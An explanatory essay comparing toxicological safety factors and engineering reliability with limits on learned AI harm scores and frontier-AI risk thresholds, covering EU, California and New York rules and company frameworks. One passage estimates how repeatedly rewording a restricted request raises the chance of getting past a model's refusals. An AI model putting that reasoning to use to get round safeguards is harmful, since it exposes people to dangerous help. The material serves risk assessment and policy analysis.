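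Because of the split, measurements can replace one part and leave the others in place, and the resulting limit can be much stricter than the default. For bisphenol A, EFSA used blood measurements instead of the default 4, and divided the mouse dose by about 15 in 2015 and by about 65 in 2023. In 2023 it divided the result by a further 50, made up of 2.5 for differences in how animals and humans react, 10 for differences among people, and the panel's extra 2.

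Regulators add further factors when the evidence is thin. They divide by a further 2 to 10, depending on the agency, if the animals received the substance for only a few months. They divide by about 3 to 10 if even the lowest tested dose did harm, and sometimes by up to 10 more if nobody has properly studied effects on the young. If the limit for the liver toxin came from a three-month rat study, a factor of 10 for the study's length would lower it to 0.006 mg/kg/day. Using a BMDL doesn't call for an extra factor. COT reports that EFSA considered one in 2009 and rejected it because limits derived from BMDLs and from NOAELs should be about equally protective on average.

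Only part of the 100-fold factor adds protection. *The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using Human Cells* points out that only two of the EPA's five usual factors lower the projected risk, while the other three convert one dose–response curve into another. Correcting for body size is one such conversion. Small animals tolerate more of most substances per kilogram, and Martin and colleagues list corrections of 7 for mice and 4 for rats. If a regulator divides a mouse dose by 10, a factor of 7 corrects for size, which leaves only about 1.4 for every other difference between mice and people.

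### Stating who is protected, and with what confidence

IPCS's *Guidance Document on Evaluating and Expressing Uncertainty in Hazard Characterization* (2017) objects that the usual factors don't specify how much protection they provide. Multiplying them also makes some limits more protective than others for no good reason.

Suppose the true animal-to-human factor is typically 3 and exceeds 10 for one substance in 20, and the same is true of the person-to-person factor. If the two vary independently and their logarithms follow bell curves, their product exceeds 100 for only one substance in 100. Dividing by 49 would be enough to cover 19 substances out of 20. With a third factor of the same kind, regulators would divide by 1,000, although 217 would cover 19 out of 20. Substances with poor data are assigned more factors, so their limits are stricter partly because multiplying the factors adds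 this extra margin.

The IPCS method replaces each fixed factor with a range of plausible values. It produces a dose and specifies the effect, the share of people who would suffer at least that effect, and the confidence level. For the liver toxin, regulators might look for the dose at which the most sensitive 1% of people would face at least a 10% extra risk of liver damage. IPCS's general-purpose ranges give the following results.

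| Step | Typical value | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| BMD in rats (mg/kg/day) | 10.5 | 6 to 18 |
| Divide by: body size, from a 500 g rat to a 70 kg person | 4.4 | 3.6 to 5.4 |
| Divide by: other differences between rats and people | 1 | 0.33 to 3 |
| Divide by: from a typical person to the most sensitive 1% | 9.7 | 2.2 to 42 |
| Dose for people (mg/kg/day) | 0.25 | 0.036 to 1.7 |

The typical dose is 10.5 divided by 4.4, 1 and 9.7, or about 0.25. To combine the ranges, we divide the top of each range by its typical value, take the logarithms of these ratios, and then take the square root of the sum of their squares. Converting the result back from a logarithm gives a factor of about 6.8. Dividing and multiplying the typical dose by this factor gives a final range of about 0.04 to 1.7.

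A regulator who wants 95% confidence would set the limit at 0.036 mg. The conventional limit of 0.06 mg provides about 89% confidence. More than half of the combined uncertainty comes from differences among people and less than a tenth from the rat study, so a bigger rat study would barely narrow the range.

*Integration of mechanistic and repeat dose toxicity data* notes that the EPA has not yet officially adopted a probabilistic approach. For HFPO-DA, a chemical used to make non-stick coatings, the paper reports a probabilistic limit of 0.0005 mg/kg/day, half the conventional one. The method doesn't need unusually rich data, though. *Advancing quantitative hazard banding using expanded probabilistic reference doses* draws on toxicity data for 10,145 substances.

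### Are the usual factors large enough?

IPCS calculated how much protection a factor of 100 gives in eight typical cases with long-term animal studies. If everyone took in exactly the permitted dose, IPCS could be 91% to 94% confident for rat studies, and 76% to 83% confident for mouse studies, that no more than 1% of people would suffer the effect. Confidence is lower for mouse studies because mice are smaller. In eight cases with shorter studies and an extra factor of 10, the confidence was 94% to 99%. IPCS calls the usual practice "reasonably conservative".

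Martin and colleagues reject the common belief that each factor of 10 represents a worst case, so that multiplying them must be too cautious. In a comparison of 61 cancer drugs, the toxic dose per kilogram was more than 10 times as high in mice as in people for 37% of the drugs. The figure was 19% for rats and 3% for dogs. This evidence has obvious weaknesses, because the patients were seriously ill and usually got the drugs by injection, but it shows that a factor of 10 often fails to cover the difference between mice and people.

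The safety factor needed for differences among people depends on how many of them the limit should protect. IPCS estimates that a factor of 10 protects all but one person in 1,000 for half of all substances. To protect all but one in 10,000, the factor must be 16 for a typical substance and more than 390 for one substance in 20. Measurement errors probably exaggerate the differences among people, but much of the data comes from drug trials in healthy adults, who vary less than the general population.

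*Current practice and recommendations for advancing how human variability and susceptibility are considered* (Varshavsky, Rayasam et al., 2023) argues that the default factor of 10 for human variability does not account for fetuses, people with existing illnesses, or people already made more vulnerable by poverty or other pollutants. It recommends a larger default and separate factors for stage of life and for other stresses.

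For example, the companion paper *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* estimates that long-term exposure to the solvent PCE in air at the EPA's limit carries a risk of harm to the nervous system of 30 to 150 per 100,000 people. The cancer risk at the same concentration is 1 per 100,000. Regulators are unlikely to have chosen such different levels of protection deliberately.

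The factors also vary with who applies them. *The Scientific Basis for Occupational Exposure Limits for Hydrogen Sulphide* compares the workplace limits that three scientific groups recommended for this poisonous gas. The groups relied on nearly the same studies and largely agreed on what each study showed, but recommended substantially different limits because they used different factors.

Defenders of the factors sometimes point out that the subject allows only limited precision, which is a good reason to accept a rough number but doesn't explain why it should be 10 rather than 5 or 20. Clausen and Cantwell (2007) offer a better defence in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, where they treat such rules as methods for making decisions, not as criteria for whether a decision is right. The rules are simple, and people use them when they can't or won't wait for better data. On this view,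 a conventional number can be useful, but complying with the rule doesn't by itself make a dose safe.

The evidence suggests that a factor of 100 is usually enough to protect 99% of people from a mild effect. Martin and colleagues report that experts generally consider a risk of one in 100,000 to one in a million acceptable. For many substances, the factor probably doesn't keep the risk that low. This matters most for substances that people take in at close to the permitted dose. When intake is hundreds of times lower, an error in the factor makes little difference.

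If sensitivity varies widely enough, a substance may have a safe dose for each individual but none for the population, because someone will react at almost any dose. *A science-based agenda for health-protective chemical assessments and decisions* therefore recommends replacing the usual limits with doses that correspond to stated risks. European food regulators still assume there is no safe dose only when a substance causes cancer by damaging DNA.

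### The margin of exposure

For such substances regulators can't calculate a safe intake. Before 2005 the advice in Europe was to keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable, which gave officials no way of deciding which substance to tackle first. EFSA wanted a measure that took account of both a substance's potency and how much of it people consume. It recommended the margin of exposure:

$$\text{margin of exposure} = \frac{\text{reference dose from the study}}{\text{dose people actually take in}}$$

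EFSA considers a margin of 10,000 or more to be of low concern if the reference dose is the BMDL for 10% extra tumours in an animal study. *Statement on the use and interpretation of the margin of exposure approach* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2025) explains the number as 100 times 100. The first 100 is the usual allowance for differences between species and among people. The second covers differences in how well people repair DNA and control cell division. It also allows for tumours that may well occur in some animals at the BMDL, and for uncertainty about how quickly the risk falls at lower doses.

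Suppose the liver toxin had instead caused tumours in this way, with the same BMDL of 6 mg/kg/day, and that people take in 0.002 mg/kg/day. The margin of exposure would be 6/0.002 = 3,000, well below EFSA's 10,000, even though intake is only a thirtieth of the 0.06 mg/kg/day that the factor of 100 would allow. Intake would have to fall to 0.0006 mg/kg/day to reach a margin of 10,000.

The tumour risk at a margin of 3,000 depends on how risk falls with dose below the BMDL. If the extra risk falls in proportion to the dose, from 10% at the BMDL, it is one in 30,000 at this intake. If it falls with the square of the dose, it is one in 90 million. Both figures apply to rats, before any allowance for human sensitivity.

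EFSA therefore uses the margin to rank substances by priority. A substance with a margin above 10,000 is not necessarily safe, and officials may still act to reduce exposure to it. EFSA also holds that companies should not deliberately add substances of this kind to food, whatever the margin.

Acrylamide is an example of a substance with a small margin of exposure. It forms when people fry, bake or roast starchy foods such as potatoes and bread. In 2015 EFSA derived BMDLs of 170 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day from tumours in mice and 430 from nerve damage in rats.

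| | Lowest average intake | Toddlers with high intake |
|---|---|---|
| Intake (µg/kg/day) | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| Margin for tumours | 425 | 50 |
| Margin for nerve damage | 1,075 | 126 |

EFSA does not assume that every dose causes nerve damage, so it compared the margins in the last row with a benchmark of roughly 100 and saw no cause for concern. The margins for tumours are far below 10,000, and EFSA did express concern about these, although studies of people had not consistently linked acrylamide in food to cancer. Even the group with the lowest average intake would have to cut it by 96% to reach a margin of 10,000, which is hardly possible without giving up many cooked foods. Since 2018, EU law has required food businesses to take steps against acrylamide, such as choosing suitable potato varieties and frying at lower temperatures.

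Margins can also account for mixtures, which the factor of 100 no longer covers. EFSA combines the margins $M_1, M_2, \ldots$ of several substances into a total:

$$M_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{1/M_1 + 1/M_2 + \cdots}$$

Two substances with margins of 10,000 each have a combined margin of 5,000, and ten of them have a combined margin of 1,000.

### Strength and load

Engineers also use safety factors. A cable that breaks at 10 tonnes and never has to lift more than 2 has a factor of 5. The extra strength allows for weak material, unexpectedly heavy loads, mistakes in the calculations and wear.

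The same factor can mean very different risks. Imagine two beams with an average strength of 200 kilonewtons that carry an average load of 100, so both have a factor of 2. If strength and load follow bell curves, the chance of failure depends on

$$\beta = \frac{\text{average strength} - \text{average load}}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_L^2}}$$

where $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_L$ are the standard deviations of strength and load. With standard deviations of 20 and 15, $\beta$ is 4 and about one beam in 30,000 fails. With standard deviations of 40 and 30, $\beta$ is 2 and one beam in 44 fails.

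For this reason *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that a single value of the safety factor has no engineering significance except as the middle of a distribution, and that the probability of failure should replace it. Modern building codes partly take this approach by using partial factors, one for each source of uncertainty. European codes typically multiply the weight of the structure by 1.35 and changing loads, such as people and furniture, by 1.5. They divide the strength of concrete by 1.5 but that of reinforcing steel by only 1.15, because steel's strength varies less. For ordinary buildings, the codes aim for a $\beta$ of 3.8 over 50 years, or about 7 failures per 100,000.

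Vrouwenvelder's *Reliability based structural design* describes such everyday calculations as simplifications of a full reliability analysis. That analysis can in principle handle every uncertainty, but engineers still add rules for robustness, for example that the loss of one column must not bring down the whole building.

Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need both probabilistic design and safety factors. Probabilities help engineers set priorities and compare safety measures. But in most applications too much is uncertain to calculate an objective probability of failure, and safety factors are indispensable against dangers that cannot be assigned a meaningful probability. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, makes a similar point about engineering design in general.

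The first beam, with a calculated risk of one in 30,000, shows why this matters. Suppose one beam in 1,000 has an unknown manufacturing fault that halves its strength. A faulty beam is only as strong as its average load, so it fails half the time. Faults alone then cause one failure per 2,000 beams, about 16 times the calculated risk. Raising the factor from 2 to 3 would cut these failures to about one in 360,000 beams, if the spread in strength stays the same. The larger factor gives this protection even if the engineer doesn't know the fault exists.

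Doorn and Hansson's position seems right, but a larger factor helps only against causes that reduce strength or increase load. A cable five times stronger than necessary does not prevent a crane operator from lowering the load onto someone. Experience also has to show that the factor is large enough. According to the National Academies, traditional criteria for structural design rest mostly on judgement, and rapid innovation gives engineers less opportunity to learn by trial and error.

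### What a ratio requires

Dividing a dose by 100 makes sense because mass has a true zero. On a scale with an arbitrary zero, such as Celsius, ratios change whenever the zero moves. A ratio of two separate measurements also needs a unit that stays the same between them. A margin of exposure might divide a dose from an old rat study by an intake from a recent food survey. If the milligram had doubled in between, the margin would be twice as large as it should be.

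Learned harm scores generally have no zero that marks the absence of harm, so dividing a limit by a safety factor doesn't reliably make it stricter. If higher scores mean more harm, dividing a limit of −3 by 100 gives −0.03, which allows more harm than before. Dividing a limit of 0 by 100 changes nothing. If retraining adds 5 to every score, the original limit of −3 becomes 2. Dividing that by 100 gives 0.02, or −4.98 on the old scale, so the same safety factor now makes the limit stricter. Safety labels don't solve this problem because they set zero at the point where half the raters would call an answer harmful.

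Developers can still subtract a margin from such a limit, for example by requiring −5 instead of −3. A shift in the scale doesn't change this 2-point margin, but developers have to convert it if retraining changes the unit. The share of answers that people label harmful does have a true zero, and its unit is fixed as long as the labelling rules and raters stay comparable. Dividing a tolerated share of 2% by 10 gives 0.2%, which allows a tenth as many harmful answers.

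## How much harm is acceptable, and who decides

Labelling answers can show how much harm a limit permits, but not how much it should permit. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a day under a limit of −3, and labelling shows that 2% of them, or 20,000 a day, are harmful. Whether this is acceptable depends on how badly the answers hurt people, what users would lose under a stricter limit, and whether the people at risk are also the ones who benefit. Labelling more answers would make the 2% estimate more precise but wouldn't answer these questions.

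### Risk thresholds

Regulators of dangerous industries often set a risk threshold, the probability above which a given amount of harm is unacceptable. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. For a member of the public, the UK's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable.

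*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines whether companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, could work in the same way. It focuses on disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, not on the insults and bad advice that harm scores also cover. It points out that companies already accept some level of risk with every release, whether or not they state it.

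A risk threshold has to specify which harms it counts. US regulators used to limit the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast pressure. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The new limit is more than three times as high as each old one, but the permitted total rose only from 90 to 100 in a million. A threshold also has to specify a period, because one that covers only harm within 12 months of a model's release would leave out harm from a weapon that takes three years to build.

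Some regulators base the acceptable level of risk on the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving, and a few weigh costs against benefits, but most seem to copy other regulators. Perhaps as a result, many use the same limit of one in a million a year for an individual's risk of death. But the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country.

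Cost-benefit analysis is hard to apply to AI. Maritime regulators used company revenue to calculate how much benefit aviation provides for each death it causes, then applied that ratio to ships. But much of the benefit of a scientific discovery made with AI might never appear in any company's revenue.

### From risk to capability

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than the alternatives because they refer to the harm itself. Risk thresholds also allow very different dangers to be measured in one unit, such as expected deaths. But nobody can yet reliably estimate the risks from frontier models. The paper therefore recommends that companies choose a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when they decide whether to release a model. A capability threshold is an ability, such as breaking into well-defended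 networks, that means a model needs extra safeguards, and testers can check for it before anyone gets hurt.

Suppose a company decides that a new model may add at most 0.01 a year to the expected number of cyberattacks that cause over $1 billion in damage, or one extra attack a century. Its experts believe that 50 groups a year attempt such an attack and that each has a 0.1% chance of success. They estimate that a model able to find flaws in ordinary software would raise that chance to 0.115%, which adds 0.0075 attacks a year. A model able to run a whole attack unaided would raise it to 0.14% and add 0.02. The company therefore sets its capability threshold between these two abilities and tests its models for both.

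The result depends on how accurate the estimates are. If 100 groups a year attempt such attacks instead of 50, even the weaker model adds 0.015 and exceeds the risk threshold. A limit on a learned harm score similarly depends on outside evidence.

Companies have mostly adopted capability thresholds without the risk thresholds that were supposed to support them. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, calls capability thresholds "an effective compromise". The Forum's later *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes a procedure in which a company adds safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and Amazon asks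 whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, but neither phrase specifies how much risk may remain.

### When the estimates are poor

AI has caused too few disasters for analysts to estimate risk by counting them, so they break a scenario into steps and multiply the probabilities. If an attack takes five steps and experts give each a 50% chance of success, the whole attack has about a 3% chance. If all five estimates are wrong by a factor of 1.5 in the same direction, the true chance could be as low as 0.4% or as high as 24%.

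A company that wants to release its model has a reason to prefer the low figure, and Koessler and colleagues warn that a calculation can give it "an added veneer of plausibility". They suggest having different people estimate each step, which makes it harder for anyone to bias the total. Until the estimates improve, they also want risk thresholds to inform decisions rather than determine them. A company that exceeds a threshold might, for example, have to notify its board or run more tests.

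In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that thresholds should be quantitative despite the uncertainty. They reviewed companies' published thresholds for cyberattacks and found that many depend on undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant", which a company can reinterpret as its models improve. Most are also yes-or-no tests, so they don't show how close a model is to the threshold.

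They propose using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables. A network for phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) might include how convincing a model's messages are, how many an attacker can send and how many recipients respond. Each variable has probabilities that depend on the variables feeding into it, so new evidence about one changes the estimate of the final harm. This makes the assumptions visible and easy to update, but it doesn't supply missing data, so the five-step estimate above would be just as uncertain inside a network.

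Other experts are also divided about numerical thresholds. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that risk thresholds should inform decisions about releasing a model averaged 1.22, while a strict rule against releasing any system that exceeds a threshold averaged 0.00. The statement that thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges averaged 0.62, and almost a third of the experts neither agreed nor disagreed with it. Schuett also co-wrote the 2024 paper on risk thresholds. The researchers caution that the survey's wording may have suggested that thresholds are desirable.

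The objection to numbers is much weaker for everyday harmful answers than for disasters, because people can count harmful answers. If they label 1,000 answers and find 20 harmful, the true share is probably between 1.3% and 3.1%. Counting doesn't work for very rare events. An airline would need about 3 billion flight hours without a particular type of failure to show by counting alone that it happens less than once in a billion hours. Aircraft engineers can instead combine the failure rates of individual parts, which they know from long experience. AI developers have no comparable records for the steps of a cyberattack. They could commit now to a maximum share of harmful answers, but any figure for catastrophic risk will be a rough guide.

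### What laws and codes require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

Developers who sign the code must estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale risk, but they may use words such as "moderate" to do so. For most risks, they must then define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier beyond the model's current abilities. They must explain why their criteria keep the risk acceptable, and they may not go ahead with a model whose risk is unacceptable.

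The code also requires companies to include an "appropriate" safety margin, but doesn't give its size. The margin has to allow for improvements in the model after testing, abilities that the tests missed, and users who get round the safeguards. Toxicologists use a factor of 100, which may be arbitrary, but anyone can check whether a company has applied it.

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must involve one of a few kinds of conduct, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

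This definition sets only the severity half of a risk threshold. For probability, it requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Two companies could agree that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to such an incident and still disagree about whether the risk is material. The definition also mainly determines which dangers a company must address, not which models it may release.

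Under SB 53, large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they define their thresholds and approach safeguards. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law doesn't require the thresholds to be measurable, so it is weaker than Jackson and colleagues suggest when they describe it as requiring measurable thresholds that automatically trigger safeguards.

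New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally went further than California's law. It would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required a yearly independent audit. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), amendments signed in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk. New York's financial regulator can write further rules under the act, but no agency has that power under California's law.

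| | Numbers for harm | Left to the developer | If a model exceeds the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | None | Tiers, acceptable risk, size of the safety margin | Don't proceed until the risk is acceptable |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Thresholds and safeguards | Follow the company's own framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |

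None of these rules sets a maximum probability of harm. The EU code allows tiers to include "other suitable metrics", so a developer could use a learned harm score but would have to justify the limit. Under SB 53, a company could publish a limit of −3 and later change how much harm that limit allows by retraining the scorer. If its framework didn't specify the scorer, the company might not have to announce the change.

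### Numbers that companies publish

A few companies have put numbers in their frameworks voluntarily. Jackson and colleagues list these for cyberattacks and other severe misuse.

| Company | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Magic | 10 times cheaper | An expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure |
| Meta | One month or more | Time that human expert teams would need to find the flaws a model finds automatically |
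| OpenAI (2023, later removed) | More than 2 times faster | Time saved on important cyber tasks |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Harm that makes an event catastrophic |

OpenAI's reason for removing its number is unknown. Thresholds that include numbers also leave much unspecified. Magic, for example, adds a scenario in which a talented computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing has "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure, but it does not say how large that chance is.

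All four numbers concern what a model makes possible or how bad the outcome would be. xAI, which makes the Grok models, has also set a behavioral limit under which its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. According to Jackson and colleagues, the company's August 2025 framework had thresholds only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

A limit on the share of queries a model answers is easy to understand and doesn't depend on an arbitrary zero. But it doesn't measure the chance that someone gets dangerous help. If each rewording of a request has an independent 5% chance of success, a person who tries 20 versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Whether a model meets the limit also depends on the test queries, since a model that refuses nearly every blunt request may answer many disguised ones.

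The grader affects the result too. Suppose a model answers 55 of 1,000 restricted queries. A grading model that recognises 80% of these answers counts 44, so the tested model passes with 4.4%. A grader that recognises 95% counts 52, so the same model fails with 5.2%. A company that publishes such a limit should also specify the grader and the queries, and explain how it will compare old and new results when either changes.

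### Baselines that move

Companies also have to decide what to compare a model's risk with. They can use a fixed point, such as the tools available in 2023, or they can use whatever is available when they release the model and count only the risk it adds.

The Frontier Model Forum warned in a June 2025 report that the second option can lead to "risk creep". Suppose each new model is allowed to add up to 0.01 major cyberattacks a year to what existing tools make possible, and ten models in a row add 0.009 each. Every model passes, but together they add 0.09, nine times the amount allowed for one. A harm limit set relative to a reference model has the same weakness if each new policy becomes the reference for the next.

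A company that keeps to a fixed baseline loses users if competitors release equally capable models with fewer safeguards, while the danger to the public stays much the same. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore allow themselves to reconsider their safeguards in that situation, as long as they remain more cautious than the competitor. Koessler and colleagues see a danger in going further and counting models that competitors are expected to release as part of the baseline, because each company could then behave recklessly in the expectation that the others will.

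Only a rule that binds all the competitors removes this problem, which is a practical reason for having regulators set the level.

### Who should choose the level

Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds. Much of the risk falls on people outside a company, who have no say in its decisions, and the company has a strong incentive to judge its own risks acceptable. The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed shared the worry about companies but didn't want governments to decide alone either.

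| Who should set thresholds | Average agreement (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, writes that deciding which trade-offs are acceptable requires public discussion and "appropriate governance structures". For now, its members make those decisions themselves with each release.

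Knowing more about a risk does not give anyone a special right to decide how much of it other people should bear. Aircraft manufacturers know more about their planes than the regulator does, but they still have to meet the regulator's figure. The best argument for letting developers set the threshold is that they know their models and how people use them. Governments, however, know more about hostile groups and about the weak points of hospitals and power grids, and both kinds of knowledge help to estimate the risk.

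Developers can help set the level by measuring how much helpfulness would be lost under a stricter limit. The multiplier in constrained training gives a rough guide. Many industries use such information under a rule called "as low as reasonably practicable". Risk above an upper threshold is unacceptable, whatever it costs to reduce. Between that threshold and a lower one, companies must keep reducing the risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The surveyed experts supported this rule for AI, with an average of 0.90. Developers would have to disclose their figures for a regulator to apply it.

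#### The raters' part in the decision

When a harm score is learned from people's labels, the raters and the developers who choose them partly decide what counts as harmful before anyone sets a limit. Suppose 70% of one group of raters and 20% of another would label frank advice about drug use harmful. If the developers hire equal numbers from both groups, 45% of the labels are "harmful" and the advice scores −0.2. If three quarters of the raters come from the stricter group, the share rises to 57.5% and the advice scores 0.3, on the harmful side of zero. Dai and colleagues wrote the list of harms themselves and kept only raters who mostly agreed with them.

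Paid raters decide whether a given answer is harmful, but nobody asks them how many harmful answers are tolerable, so their votes can't justify a limit of −3 or any other number. Having them judge individual answers is still defensible, because somebody has to do it and they are probably closer to the public than a company's managers are. Consistent instructions also make their labels easier to reproduce.

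Wider consultation could help with both questions, although the surveyed experts were lukewarm about it. They rated input from the general public 0.66, compared with 1.43 for input from academic and research institutions, and some doubted that the public has the necessary technical knowledge. That doubt is reasonable when the task is to estimate the probability of an attack on a power grid, but it is less convincing for insults or medical advice, where the people affected can judge the harm at least as well as an engineer can.

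### How other industries divide the work

In aviation and nuclear power, the regulator sets the level of risk and the company has to show that it meets that level. When US nuclear regulators set their safety goals in 1983, they consulted the public and compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. They use the goals mainly to decide which safety measures to require of all plants, much as Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds.

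In the EU, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the science and proposes a tolerable intake, and the European Commission and the member states decide what to permit. Officials can then weigh costs and alternatives without changing the scientific estimate. If they allow more of a substance than EFSA considers safe, the difference is visible.

Technical work can never be fully separated from value judgements, as the dispute over bisphenol A shows. Before EFSA's scientists could calculate a tolerable dose, they had to decide whether a rise in immune cells should count as harm, which is partly a question of values. The instructions for raters contain the same kind of judgement. Developers should therefore publish those instructions along with the limit, so that others can dispute the definition of harm separately from the permitted amount.

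The same AI company usually writes the rating instructions, trains the scorer, chooses the limit and decides whether its model complies. The surveyed experts favoured having accredited third parties check compliance (1.28). The EU code is a small step in that direction. It requires companies, with some exceptions, to give independent evaluators access to their models after release, but the company still decides what level of risk is acceptable.

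## Working out a defensible limit for a learned harm score

Unlike toxicologists, developers who set a limit on a learned harm score usually start from the score, and few find out how much harm the limit allows.

| | Toxicology | Limits on learned harm scores |
|---|---|---|
| What people measure | Harm in animals at several doses | Scores of a policy's answers |
| Unit | Milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day | Points on a scale that retraining can change |
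| Stated acceptable response | A benchmark response, such as 10% extra risk | Usually none |
| Reference point | The BMDL | Zero, or the model's own starting score |
| Allowance for uncertainty | Division, often by 100 | Usually none, sometimes a margin for sampling error |
| Actual exposure | Intake, from food surveys | Not part of the limit |
| Trigger for revision | New evidence, or a new method if intake is close to the limit | Usually none |

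The last row reflects EFSA's practical choice not to reopen every older assessment when it changed its statistical method in 2022. More and colleagues considered reassessment least necessary where people take in less than a tenth of the permitted dose. They also ask assessors to report the ratio of the benchmark dose's upper bound to its lower bound as a measure of uncertainty. For the invented liver toxin, with bounds of 18 and 6 mg, the ratio is 3. Nobody who publishes a limit of −3 reports a comparable measure of its uncertainty.

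### What does not carry over

Developers can't apply the safety factor directly, because dividing a limit of −3 by 10 loosens it to −0.3. On an anchored and calibrated scale, this change raises the chance of a harmful label at the limit from 4.7% to 43%.

A harm score also differs from a dose, which an experimenter chooses and which causes the liver damage. The score is an estimate of the damage itself, and it can be wrong. Removing a few alarming words from an answer may lower its score and leave it just as dangerous.

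AI researchers have run dose–response experiments with training data as the dose. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe images, such as violent or sexual ones. Each model then produced 10,000 images, 90% of them from prompts written to provoke unsafe output, and automated classifiers checked the images for unsafe content.

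| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of generated images |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

A toxicologist could derive a limit from these figures. By the extra-risk formula, a 10% response corresponds to 24.9% unsafe output, and a straight line between the two middle doses reaches that level at about 4.6% unsafe training images. But a limit of 4.6% would be useless as a safety standard, because the model would still produce unsafe images for a quarter of the test prompts. Most of that harm occurs even at a dose of zero. The rate also depends on the prompts, since ordinary ones led to about 1% unsafe images at every dose. Friedrich and colleagues derive no limit from their curve. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) treats the number of extra fine-tuning examples as a dose and tests for a trend in the rate of harmful answers,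 but it doesn't derive a limit either.

A chemical also stays the same while toxicologists study it, whereas constrained training changes the policy, so developers have to measure harm again afterwards.

A food limit set per kilogram of body weight protects each person however many others eat the same food. A limit on a chatbot's rate of harmful answers does not protect individuals in this way, because someone who asks 100 questions a day runs about 100 times the risk of someone who asks one. If use of the chatbot grows a thousandfold, so does the number of harmful answers, although the rate and the limit stay the same.

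### Stating the harm, the rate and the prompts

These differences suggest applying the toxicologists' procedure to the rate of harmful answers and using the learned score only to control that rate. An invented example shows how this could work.

A company has trained a chatbot to answer questions about medicines. It wants to set a harm score above which the chatbot withholds its answer and refers the user to a pharmacist. An answer counts as harmful if at least two of three pharmacists judge that an adult who followed it would probably need medical treatment. The tolerated rate is 1 harmful answer per 1,000 that users receive, and ideally someone other than the company should set it.

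The company writes down the definition and the rate before it sees any results. Otherwise, as Koessler and colleagues warn, it could declare whatever risk it measures acceptable in hindsight.

A rate is only meaningful for a particular set of prompts, so the company draws a random sample from the medicine questions that users sent last month, after removing personal details. A ready-made test set would be easier to get but may bear little resemblance to actual use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two popular collections of harmful requests with 9,089 questions from real chatbot users. By two measures, the prompts in the collections resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' questions. If a test leaves out the questions that lead to harm in practice, even a perfect result puts no upper bound on harm in use.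 Kaur adds that the collections may still resemble real attacks, but nobody knows because no large public collection of real attacks exists.

### Choosing the cut-off

The trained policy now answers 4,000 of the sampled questions, and the pharmacists label every answer without seeing its score. Having a language model label the answers would be risky. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026), three automated judges rated 32%, 41% and 55% of a set of answers dangerous, while people rated 15% dangerous. The automated judges often rated answers dangerous even when they mentioned a risk and declined to give the harmful advice.

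The company then counts the harmful answers that each possible cut-off would let through.

| Cut-off | Answers withheld | Answers released | Harmful answers released | Harmful per 1,000 released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4,000 | 22 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 100 | 3,900 | 7 | 1.8 |
| −2 | 250 | 3,750 | 2 | 0.5 |
| −4 | 600 | 3,400 | 0 | 0 |

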